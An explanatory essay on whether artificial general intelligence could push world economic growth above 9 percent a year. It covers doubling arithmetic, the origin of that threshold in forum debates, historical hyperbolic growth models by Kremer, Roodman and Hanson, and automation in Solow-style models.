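# Would artificial general intelligence push economic growth above 9 percent a year?

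## What 9 percent growth means and where the line comes from

Economic growth is the yearly rise in what an economy produces. The world economy grows by about 3 percent a year. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do it. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how it would affect growth. Some expect growth to exceed 9 percent a year, and at 9 percent the economy doubles about every eight years. Some of them also expect growth to keep accelerating after that, which is known as the economic singularity. Others hold that growth would stay well below 9 percent even with AGI, because some work would remain slow and factories, customers and institutions take time to adjust.

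### Output and its growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year. A loaf of bread counts as a final good, but the flour the baker bought to make it does not, because the price of the loaf already covers the flour. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for changes in prices. If a country's GDP rises by 8 percent before that adjustment and prices rise by 5 percent, real GDP has grown by a little under 3 percent.

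Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' real GDP. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects it to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027 (Nordqvist 2026, *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock*). This headline figure values each country's output by what money buys there, which gives more weight to poorer, faster-growing countries than market exchange rates do. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) lists growth at market rates in a separate table. In ordinary years, the choice of exchange rates changes measured world growth by less than a percentage point, which is too little to matter for a 9 percent threshold.

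Total output is the number of people times output per person, so the two growth rates roughly add up. If output per person grows by 2 percent and the population by 1 percent, total output grows by about 3 percent. Output per person can grow through new ideas or through adopting machines and methods that already exist elsewhere. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines the frontier as the country or countries with the most advanced technology and the highest GDP per person. A frontier economy has nobody to copy, so it must grow mainly through new ideas. The United States usually stands in for the frontier, and its output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. A poorer country can grow faster for a while by adopting what others already use, which economists call catch-up growth.

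The IMF currently forecasts 2026 growth of 2.1 percent in the advanced economies, 3.7 percent in emerging and developing ones, and 7.0 percent in India, according to Hou Xintong's report for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (2026). Individual countries have grown faster than 9 percent a year while catching up with the leading economies. It would be harder for the whole world to do this, because catch-up growth slows as countries close the gap. To keep growing at 9 percent, the world would eventually need the leading economies to advance several times faster than they have since the nineteenth century.

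### The arithmetic of doubling

An economy growing at a yearly rate g is (1 + g)^t times its starting size after t years. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 9 percent this is 0.693 / 0.0862, or 8.04 years. (Dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer for low rates.)

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
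|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 9% | 8 years | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| 15% | 5 years | 8.1 times | 66 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,620 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 32,768 times | about 1.1 billion times |

Small differences in the left column become large ones in the right. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) therefore advise first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes only 4.7 percent growth a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as they were at the start.

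They add that growth would not jump overnight, and after a slow start it would have to be faster later to reach the same level. Suppose the world economy grows at 3 percent a year for five years but still reaches 3.6 times its present size after fifteen, the same as with 9 percent growth throughout. Growth would then have to average about 12 percent a year over the last ten years. The advice to think in levels does bias people somewhat toward low forecasts, since few people in 1950 would have guessed the level of output in China in 2020. But it is a good test of whether someone who says "15 percent" understands what a few decades of it would mean.

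### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI describe what the AI can do. A model of AI progress from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, uses the term for AI that can readily perform roughly all cognitive tasks, such as writing software, running a firm's accounts or designing an experiment. This definition doesn't specify whether there are robots that can lay bricks and change hospital beds, how much a unit of AI work costs, or how many copies the available chips can run. Each of these matters a great deal for growth, and authors make different assumptions about them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review from the research group Epoch AI, analyzes AI that can flexibly replace human labor across most or all economic tasks. That is a stronger assumption than cognitive ability alone, so a growth rate derived from it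 does not necessarily apply to an AGI confined to computers.

Davidson reports that Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, used "transformative AI" for AI that drives GWP to grow at roughly 20 to 30 percent a year. Transformative AI in this sense would push growth above 9 percent by definition. AGI might not, because a machine could do all the thinking people do and the economy might still grow at 5 percent.

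### Where the 9 percent line comes from

On 10 December 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked readers of the online forum LessWrong which technologies other than AGI could make the world economy double in less than eight years. He described this as growth of "9%+ per year", significantly faster than the fastest-growing countries at the time.

Kokotajlo's own candidates were cheap energy from solar panels or fusion, cheap materials from asteroids or automated mines, robots and self-driving cars, 3D printing, and AI limited to particular jobs. None looked sufficient. Energy and materials had become far cheaper in the United States over 200 years, yet from a quick look Kokotajlo thought American growth rates had hardly changed. In the data Kokotajlo had to hand, world growth was last below half its present rate in 1875, leaving aside the Great Depression. If it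 had taken all the change between 1875 and 2020 to double the growth rate once, advances such as better batteries seemed unlikely to double it again.

When asked in the comments why AGI should succeed where these would fail, Kokotajlo replied, "Because singularity." Kokotajlo added in the same comment that if even AGI did not lift growth above 9 percent, the conclusion would be that economic growth is a bad gauge of what people worry about, not that AGI is unimportant. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) later made that case separately.

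Some replies on the forum doubted the barrier. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered that past accelerations had come from many improvements building on one another, and that software could take over most present jobs piece by piece without any single system qualifying as AGI. Christiano also thought the American record was a poor guide, because settlers taking new land had inflated early growth there. British output per person grew by 0.4 percent a year in 1800–1850 and by 2.4 percent in 1950–2000, so large changes in the growth rate had happened before. In another exchange, Kokotajlo granted that world growth could exceed 9 percent for a few years if poorer countries suddenly adopted the best existing technology, but expected that adoption to take decades.

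The eight-year figure comes from a way of describing AI progress that Christiano had proposed earlier. "Takeoff" usually means the passage from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world, and people had long argued over whether it would be slow or fast without agreeing on what those words meant. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) defined them by the growth of world output. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling. Annual growth is about 9 percent for a doubling in eight years, 19 percent for four, 41 percent for two and 100 percent for one.

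The word "completes" matters because the criterion would hold automatically if the two doublings could overlap. An economy that doubles within a single year, without having shrunk beforehand, has also at least doubled over the four years that end with it. The four-year doubling therefore has to end before the one-year doubling begins. "Slow" is also relative, since Christiano expected that AI somewhat short of the most powerful kind would already produce growth of perhaps 50 percent a year, years before anything produced 100 percent.

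Nine percent entered the debate as the lowest of these growth rates, and Kokotajlo introduced it with the word "say". No growth model has a threshold there. The figure is useful in practice because it is about three times present world growth, high enough that ordinary good fortune would not produce it and low enough that a sceptic of more extreme forecasts can still dispute it.

### Other lines in use

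Most of the literature uses a higher threshold. Forecasting tournaments have asked about growth above 15 percent, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager between AI optimists and sceptics that also uses 15 percent. The optimists win if US real GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15 percent above its previous peak, set a year or more earlier.

Growth of 30 percent a year is usually called "explosive growth". Davidson uses the term for GWP growth above that rate, and Erdil and Besiroglu use it for a year in which GWP exceeds 130 percent of its highest earlier value. Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders adopted the 130 percent rule for a bet that runs to 2043, the terms of which appear in *Explosive Growth Bet*. An equal jump in the world's energy consumption is another way to win. World output would double every two to three years at such a rate,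 which is unprecedented even for developing countries in rapid catch-up, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth*. Moll and Imas quote Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who recommends planning for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. They interpret this as growth of 100 percent a year.

Measuring growth against an earlier peak avoids counting recoveries as new growth. An economy that falls from 100 to 85 in a disaster and climbs back to 100 the next year grows by almost 18 percent that year, but is only as large as it was before the disaster. The same precaution makes sense at 9 percent, because the rebound from a smaller slump would be enough to cross that line.

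These lines also measure different things, so a result on one may be little guide to another. If a country that makes up a quarter of world output grows at 15 percent while everyone else stays at 3, world growth is 6 percent. That country would have to grow at 27 percent to raise world growth to 9 percent on its own. A world economy that grew at 12 percent a year for a decade would roughly triple but still fall short of "explosive growth".

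### The two positions

The case for very fast growth rests on the idea that an economy could build more AI workers as its output rises, which it can't do with people. Davidson describes a loop in which more ideas bring more output, more output pays for more AI systems, and those systems find more ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth once AI can replace human labor across most tasks, and that the usual objections are rarely quantified. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. In a post for Open Philanthropy, Davidson gave explosive growth this century at least a 10 percent chance, multiplying a better than 30 percent chance that human-level AI arrives in time by a better than one-in-three chance that it then causes such growth. People inside AI companies often expect fast growth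 much sooner. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as expecting 10 to 15 percent a year.

Moll and Imas hold the opposing view, even though they expect AI's abilities to explode. They accept that nothing in growth theory keeps growth in single digits, but they object that double-digit growth needs several conditions to hold at once. Automation has to spread fast through the whole economy, and spending has to keep going to the automated goods instead of shifting to whatever still needs people or scarce materials. Somebody has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to make it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much value, and AI has to automate research so well that technological progress itself takes off. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent in advanced economies extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and regard 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable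 baseline. They decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. Davidson's horizon is the end of the century, so part of their disagreement with him is about dates, and someone could consistently accept both views.

### Crossing the line, staying above it, accelerating

"AGI would push growth above 9 percent" can mean that growth passes 9 percent once, stays above it, or keeps rising afterwards. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

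Growth could temporarily exceed 9 percent if AI raised output by enough in a short enough time. Economists call a one-time rise in output a level effect. It raises the growth rate only until the rise is complete. If AI made the world economy 76 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, and the gain arrived evenly over ten years on top of 3 percent growth, the economy would grow at 9 percent a year for those ten years and then return to 3 percent. If the same gain took thirty years, growth would stay below 5 percent. The technology and its eventual benefit are the same in both cases, which is why the speed of adoption matters so much in the dispute.

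Growth that stays above 9 percent cannot come from a single gain of that sort. It needs a continuing source, such as machines that build more machines, or inventions that arrive several times faster than they do today. The growth rate doesn't have to rise, since an economy that doubles every eight years for a century grows enormously at a constant rate.

Growth accelerates when each doubling of output takes less time than the one before. If the doublings take 8 years, then 4, 2, 1 and so on, infinitely many of them fit into 16 years, so output mathematically becomes infinite at that date. This is hyperbolic growth, and the date is a singularity in the mathematical sense. In the real world, "singularity" can only mean a long, self-reinforcing acceleration that some limit eventually stops. Erdil and Besiroglu, drawing on an earlier survey of growth models, distinguish hyperbolic growth from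 growth whose rate rises without bound while output stays finite at every date. This second kind occurs if the doublings take 8 years, then 4, 2.7, 2 and so on (8 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4), because their total time has no upper limit even though each is shorter than the last.

Growth can also accelerate while it is still far below 9 percent, for example by rising from 3 percent to 4 and then to 5. According to Davidson, world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 percent to 0.3 percent, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 percent to 3 percent.

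## The singularity argument from the history of growth

According to the singularity argument, growth sped up for thousands of years because a larger economy supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This acceleration ended when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AGI could restart it, because economic output would then fund more AI systems that have ideas, without the need for a larger population.

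### How people and ideas fed each other

For most of history, nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, the income at which births balance deaths. When a better crop or tool raised output, more children survived, and the population grew until income per person fell back to about its old level. In the long run, better technology therefore increased the population but barely raised living standards.

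More people meant more inventors. Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a plough. Working out how to smelt iron takes the same effort whether a thousand people or a billion will use the method. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

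The simplest model in economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) assumes that technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people, and that population grows in step with technology. The growth rate of population is then proportional to population itself, so a world of 200 million people should grow twice as fast, in percentage terms, as a world of 100 million. Bacteria in a dish, by contrast, might double every half hour whether there are a thousand of them or a million, until the food runs out.

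*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), an essay for Open Philanthropy, gives an example of why growth speeds up. An economy begins with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling the level of technology doubles it again, to 4. There is now four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by four units, from 2 to 6. Tripling all the inputs, including technology, raises output ninefold, to 36, compared with a fourfold rise in the first generation. If technology had stayed at its starting level, output would have doubled each generation, from 1 to 2 to 4, which is ordinary exponential growth.

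### The formula and its infinite date

The simplest equation with this property is

dY/dt = cY^(1+x)

where Y is output, c is a constant and x measures how strongly the size of the economy speeds up its growth. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, g = cY^x. If x is zero, the growth rate is the constant c and growth is exponential. If x is above zero, the growth rate rises with output. With x = 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate, and with x = 0.5 it raises the growth rate by 41 percent.

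To find how g changes over time, note that a 1 percent rise in output raises g by x percent. Output rises at the rate g, so g rises at the rate x·g, which means dg/dt = x·g². Equivalently, 1/g falls by x every year. Starting from a growth rate g0, this gives

g(t) = g0 / (1 − x·g0·t)

The bottom of the fraction shrinks steadily and reaches zero at

t* = 1 / (x·g0)

At that date both the growth rate and output are infinite. With x = 1 and initial growth of 3 percent, t* is 1/0.03, or about 33 years.

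| Years from the start | Growth rate | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 |
| 16.7 | 6% | 2 times |
| 25 | 12% | 4 times |
| 29.2 | 24% | 8 times |
| 31.3 | 48% | 16 times |
| 33.3 | infinite | infinite |

Most of the acceleration comes late. Halfway to the date when growth becomes infinite, it has only reached 6 percent. That date also depends heavily on x, and nobody has direct knowledge of its value. The wait is 67 years if x = 0.5 and 333 years if x = 0.1.

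### Why the acceleration stopped, and where AGI comes in

Growth at the frontier has not followed this path since the late nineteenth century. Davidson places the break at about 1880, with the demographic transition, the shift from large families to small ones. In Kremer's fuller model, the feedback loop ends on its own. People can only have children so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, births fail to keep up and income per person rises. Extra income leads to more surviving children when incomes are low, but to fewer when incomes are high, because parents' time becomes more valuable and they spend more on educating each child. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

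Extra output could still buy machines and schooling, but it no longer led to a larger population. If ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, and steady growth requires an exponentially growing research workforce. Rich countries have had such a workforce for most of the past century, and their growth has been roughly constant. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that idea-based models can therefore account for both the earlier acceleration and its absence since 1880.

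For the world as a whole, the acceleration lasted longer because many poorer countries industrialized and went through the demographic transition later. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) describes world population and output from the year 1 to 1973 with hyperbolic curves.

Roodman is less sure that the acceleration is over. Economists can easily explain why growth should speed up, but their models usually produce constant growth only because they assume that something, such as technology, grows at a constant rate. Steady population growth might explain steady income growth, but population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed close to its average of 1.7 percent. The two centuries of steady income growth could therefore be a pause in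 the acceleration. However, the number of researchers kept rising even as population growth slowed, which weakens this objection.

AGI would repair the broken link, because higher output could pay for more AI systems even if people didn't have more children. Davidson argues that because the old loop produced accelerating growth, we should expect by default that a restored loop would too. The new loop might also run faster, since a person takes two decades to grow up, while another copy of a trained AI system needs only hardware to run on.

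The analogy supports acceleration in general but is weak evidence of how strong it would be. The value of x that fits human history describes farmers and craftsmen spreading over the land. The value for machines could be larger, smaller or below zero, depending partly on how quickly automated research runs into harder problems. AGI would also have to replace people in both production and research, or the remaining human work would slow the feedback loop.

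### The evidence from population

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, divided into 37 periods. A few of these periods show the pattern.

| Period | Population at the start | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 million | 0.005% |
| 4000–3000 BC | 7 million | 0.07% |
| 1–200 | 170 million | 0.06% |
| 1500–1600 | 425 million | 0.25% |
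| 1800–1850 | 900 million | 0.58% |
| 1960–1970 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980–1990 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

If the loop is real, population's growth rate should be proportional to its size. Kremer found roughly this relation. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year, the fitted line passed close to zero, and population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. Giving long periods more weight than short ones reduced this to 62 percent but left the slope almost unchanged. Kremer also estimated the power of population that best fit the growth rate, and got values from 0.9 to 1.4, where 1 means exact proportionality.

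The table also shows that the relation is loose before modern times. The world had 24 times as many people in the year 1 as in 4000 BC, so its population should have grown 24 times as fast, but it grew slightly more slowly. Kremer acknowledges that the unweighted regression depends heavily on the last part of the record, though in the weighted version population is a statistically significant predictor at every date after 4000 BC.

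A different test does not use the time series. Around 10,000 BC the ice sheets melted, and over the following millennia rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. The regions with more land had more people at the start, so they should have invented more. When Europeans restored contact, the Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometer. The Americas had cities and calendars, with 0.36 people per square kilometer, and Australia had hunter-gatherers, with 0.03. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. The ranking by technology matches the ranking by land area, and the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 120.

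This is better evidence that population matters for invention than that growth is hyperbolic. Five regions are too few to separate the effect of population from the other advantages of a large landmass, such as more species to domesticate. When Kremer calibrated the equation to fit the Old World, it predicted about a sixth of the estimated population density in the Americas.

### The evidence from output

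Roodman modeled GWP instead of population, reasoning that an economy's capacity to innovate depends on its output as well as its population. His series runs from 10,000 BC, when 4 million people living on $400 a year produced $1.6 billion, to 2019, when the world produced $73.6 trillion (in 1990 dollars). Earlier researchers had fitted smooth curves to such data. Roodman's model adds random shocks at every moment, so a plague or a lucky invention changes the path of output from then on. In the model, the growth rate depends on output raised to a power, as in the formula above, plus a constant for depreciation and a random term.

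The technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), gives 0.55 as the best-fitting value of the power x in the formula, with a standard error of 0.05. Roodman then simulated thousands of alternative histories from the fitted model. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In simulations run forward from 2019, the median path reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman makes clear that this last figure assumes the model is true.

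The model's good fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the model allows for very different histories. In simulations that start in 10,000 BC, one economy explodes before 3000 BC, while others still have not exploded by AD 5000. The median year of explosion is 1527.

Roodman also compared each observation with forecasts from the model fitted only to earlier data. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and GWP in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. Growth in the nineteenth century was thus faster than the model's smooth curve predicts. All four observations since 1990 were low relative to the forecasts.

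Leaving random shocks aside, for output to become infinite in 2047, 28 years after 2019, with x = 0.55, growth in 2019 would have to be 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5 percent a year. World output had in fact doubled since 2000, which is 3.7 percent a year. Starting from 3 percent growth, the same formula makes output infinite in 61 years. The 2047 date is based on the level of output, which is now growing more slowly than the curve implies.

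### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, read the same kind of data as a series of separate eras, each with its own constant growth rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) estimates that output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and that it doubles every 6.3 years once industry fully takes over. Each new era's economy starts small inside the old one, keeps growing at its own faster rate and eventually dominates.

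This description fits much better than a single hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7 percent compared with 10 percent. But it has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three, so some improvement was guaranteed. In a fairer test, Hanson fitted the models to data up to 1900 and used them to predict growth over the next century. Output grew 37-fold by 2000. A version that adds four exponential curves predicted 35-fold growth, and the version with three modes, which Hanson preferred, predicted 22-fold.

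Hanson asked what would follow if the next jump resembled the earlier ones, each of which made growth more than a hundred times faster. In his preferred version, the economy would double about every two weeks. The simpler version gives a doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years, and *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an earlier online announcement of the idea, suggested one month to four years. Two or three past transitions are too few to predict the next one precisely. The preferred version also overestimates recent growth. It puts the midpoint of the shift from farming to industry in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5 percent a year at that point, halfway between the two modes. The world economy has been growing much more slowly.

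The implications of history for AGI depend on whether growth accelerated along a smooth curve or in a few jumps. If a single process drove the acceleration, restoring the part of it that is now missing should make growth accelerate again. If farming and industry were separate breakthroughs with separate causes, they show that growth can jump but give little reason to think AGI will cause the next jump.

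The data are probably too poor to settle the question. Population estimates rest partly on Roman and Chinese censuses for the years since about 200 BC, and on archaeology for earlier years. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures both Kremer and Roodman use, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman adopts margins of error of plus or minus 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC.

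The output data are worse, because most of the income figures before 1500 are not separate observations. Roodman had estimates of income per person for the years 1 and 1000, assumed subsistence in 10,000 BC, and filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. A curve fitted to the series therefore partly reflects these assumptions. The series shows world income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, across the Black Death, although historians think that survivors in Europe became better off.

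Ben Garfinkel, who commented on drafts of both Roodman's and Davidson's work, has taken this criticism furthest. He argues that the estimates for the premodern world are too unreliable to establish a smooth hyperbolic trend, and that a few distinct revolutions, especially the Industrial Revolution, explain the record at least as well.

Kremer anticipated part of this. Random errors in the population figures should obscure the relation between population and growth. They also bias the estimate against his finding, because if a count is too low, growth up to the next count looks too high, and small populations seem to grow fast. Three other published population series give similar results. Roodman gave the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones. These replies help defend the claim that growth was faster when the world was larger. They are a much weaker defense of the claim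 that growth rose smoothly, and the run of surprises Roodman himself found in the nineteenth century counts against that claim.

Better data are unlikely to overturn the finding that growth has accelerated. Income per person in the United States is now roughly a hundred times what a person needs to avoid starvation. At the modern growth rate of 2 percent a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 230 years, so growth cannot have continued at that rate for much longer than that.

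### Is a rise from 0.3 to 3 percent a precedent?

Davidson drew on this history to argue that economists should not dismiss growth of 30 percent. World growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3 percent to 3 percent, and might do so again. The economist Benjamin Jones, a reviewer of Davidson's report, agreed that growth had accelerated a great deal but rejected the inference. He argued that the ratio of modern to ancient growth depends almost entirely on the ancient rate, which nobody knows well. If that rate was 0.03 percent, growth has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite, yet no one concludes that infinite growth has a precedent. The difference between the two rates is much less sensitive to the ancient figure. Growth has risen by about 3 percentage points from any of these starting rates, and it has never risen by anything like 30.

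Jones also considered growth of 30 percent a year in income per person, which would raise incomes roughly a thousandfold in a little over 25 years. That is ten times the rise from the edge of starvation to present-day America. People would have to invent things on that scale and also build and install them, while the owners of the old equipment tried to stop the change.

Davidson conceded that the ratio is sensitive, so he gave it less weight. But an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to argue, wrongly, against 3 percent growth, because growth had only ever risen by 0.3 percentage points and an economy doubling every 25 years would have seemed absurd. Davidson also proposed counting only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of output, which excludes the near-zero rates that make the ratio meaningless. The report claims only that 120 years of steady growth is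 too short a period to rule out another increase.

Whether history offers a precedent for 9 percent growth depends on how the increase is measured. Going from 3 to 9 percent would triple the growth rate, which is well within what has happened before. It would also add 6 percentage points, whereas the historical increase was 3 points and repeating it would bring growth only to 6 percent. Neither measure is strong evidence without a cause for the increase. In Kremer's model, the cause is a feedback loop in which growth depends on how many minds the economy can support, and growth in turn allows it to support more. This loop is the useful part of the precedent, but Jones's doubts about construction and resistance apply to it as well.

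### What an infinite answer means

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population data and predicted, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. The hyperbola that best fits Hanson's output data reached infinity in 2004.

The usual reply to such dates is that a model no longer applies when it gives an infinite result, which is also how physicists treat infinities in their equations. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, draws a comparison with exponential growth, which describes the early spread of many things very well until some limit flattens the curve. A hyperbola could likewise describe growth well for a short time, during which output would increase enormously.

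Ord also gives one reason why output cannot actually become infinite. Ord discusses AI systems that improve AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any feedback loop. The equation dY/dt = cY^(1+x) assumes that every gain feeds back instantly. In practice each cycle takes time, whether to raise a child, build a factory or train a model. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, even a single day, only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so output never becomes infinite, however large the gain per cycle. A true singularity requires cycles to shorten toward zero fast enough, for example by halving each time. With a minimum cycle time, growth in the equations can still accelerate without limit.

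Roodman had similarly argued that the time people need to adopt inventions turns an infinite forecast into a very large but finite one. In another of Roodman's simulations, production used up natural resources, and the economy took off as before, exhausted those resources and collapsed. The numbers were illustrative, but the simulation shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without implying that it continues.

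A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* argued that Kremer's equation worked only until richer people stopped having more children, and that any model of early growth would naturally stop working at some point. This is a good reason not to extrapolate the curve, but a weaker objection to the argument that AGI would accelerate growth. Proponents of that argument accept that the old feedback loop broke, explain why, and predict acceleration only if something restores it.

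The historical curve doesn't show how far such a repaired loop could run before hitting a limit. That depends on factories, energy and research. The loop would not have to run far to produce 9 percent growth, though, since a hyperbolic path with x = 1 reaches that rate once output has tripled.

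## Machines that replace workers

AGI could speed up growth even without producing new ideas. If machines could do people's jobs, investment would add labor as well as equipment. How much this raises growth depends mainly on the cost and lifespan of a machine that does one person's work.

### Capital and a fixed workforce

The standard growth model, which the economist Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, makes output Y depend on capital K (machines, buildings, vehicles), labor L and technology A:

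Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent. In a competitive economy, it also equals capital's share of income, roughly one third. Doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 26 percent, since 2^(1/3) is 1.26. Doubling them again adds another 26 percent but takes twice as many new machines as the first doubling did, a pattern economists call diminishing returns to capital.

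Some capital also wears out or becomes obsolete each year, which is called depreciation. An economy with three units of capital for each unit of yearly output might invest 25 percent of its output and lose 5 percent of its capital a year. For each unit of output, it would build 0.25 units of capital and lose 0.15, so its capital would grow by 0.10/3, or 3.3 percent. Its output would grow by only a third of that, 1.1 percent.

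Because capital is growing faster than output, replacing worn-out machines takes up a growing share of investment. Once there are five units of capital per unit of output, replacement takes up all investment and growth stops, with output 29 percent higher than at the start. Investing more would let output rise further before growth stopped.

Growth continues because technology improves. Better technology raises output directly, and the extra output pays for more capital, which raises output again. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones show that these two effects together make output per person grow in the long run at g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of technology. If g is 1.3 percent and α is one third, this is about 2 percent, close to the historical US rate.

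Automation raises α because capital replaces labor in more tasks. If technology still improves at 1.3 percent a year, α would have to reach about 0.86 for the economy to grow at 9 percent. At α = 1, where capital performs every task, the formula divides by zero and no longer applies.

### When machines do all the work

If machines do all the work, there is no fixed workforce for them to share, and twice as many machines produce twice as much. Output is then proportional to capital:

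Y = aK

The constant a is the yearly output of one unit of capital. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey they revised in 2025, interpret it as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. If the economy invests a share s of its output and loses a share δ of its capital each year, its growth rate is

growth = s × a − δ

Returns no longer diminish, so this rate can continue indefinitely, but it need not be high. In the illustrative economy, a is 1/3, so growth is 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 3.3 percent. Full automation would turn growth that was falling to zero into permanent growth at about the world economy's current rate.

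To grow faster, the economy has to invest more or get more output from each unit of capital. The table shows the capital-output ratio (1/a, the units of capital per unit of yearly output) at which a fully automated economy would grow 9 or 30 percent a year. The 25 percent depreciation rate represents an economy whose capital wears out as fast as computer chips. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Share of output invested | Depreciation per year | Ratio needed for 9% growth | Ratio needed for 30% growth |
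|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 1.8 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 40% | 5% | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 25% | 1.2 | 0.73 |

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would dramatically raise growth unless saving is negligible or *a* is very low. On these numbers, *a* doesn't have to be unusually low to keep growth below 9 percent. Even with the example's ratio of three, which is a little below the American one, growth would reach 9 percent only if the economy invested about 42 percent of its output. Erdil and Besiroglu note that East Asian countries have saved about 40 percent, so that rate would be extreme but not unheard of.

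The ratio of capital to output in an automated economy could differ greatly from today's. Machines that replace workers count as capital, which raises the ratio. But factories could run day and night, which would lower it, and an economy geared toward growth could build steelworks and machine tools instead of shops and restaurants.

### How cheap a machine worker has to be

Erdil and Besiroglu worked out how cheap AI workers would have to be for growth of 30 percent. They start from the Solow equation with technology fixed, and give labor an exponent of 0.7 and capital 0.3. AI systems count as labor, and the economy can build more of them. It divides its investment between AI workers, at a cost of c dollars each, and ordinary capital, in the proportion that gives the fastest long-run growth. They set the level of technology so that the equation reproduces the American economy of 2019, in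 which 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced $20 trillion a year. Growth then exceeds 30 percent if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is again the share of output saved and invested. At 20 percent saving the threshold is about $15,000 per AI worker, and at 40 percent it is about $40,000.

Their estimate of the actual cost was also about $15,000. It uses a best guess by Joseph Carlsmith, who studied the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy, that matching the brain takes about 10^15 calculations a second, and it assumes that AI software would be as efficient as the brain. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, cost about $30,000 and could do roughly that many calculations in ordinary use. If the brain did ten times as many, which Carlsmith also considered possible, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and growth would fall from 30 percent to 6 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu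 accept that explosive growth would then be unlikely at 2023 prices, but they expect prices to keep halving about every two and a half years.

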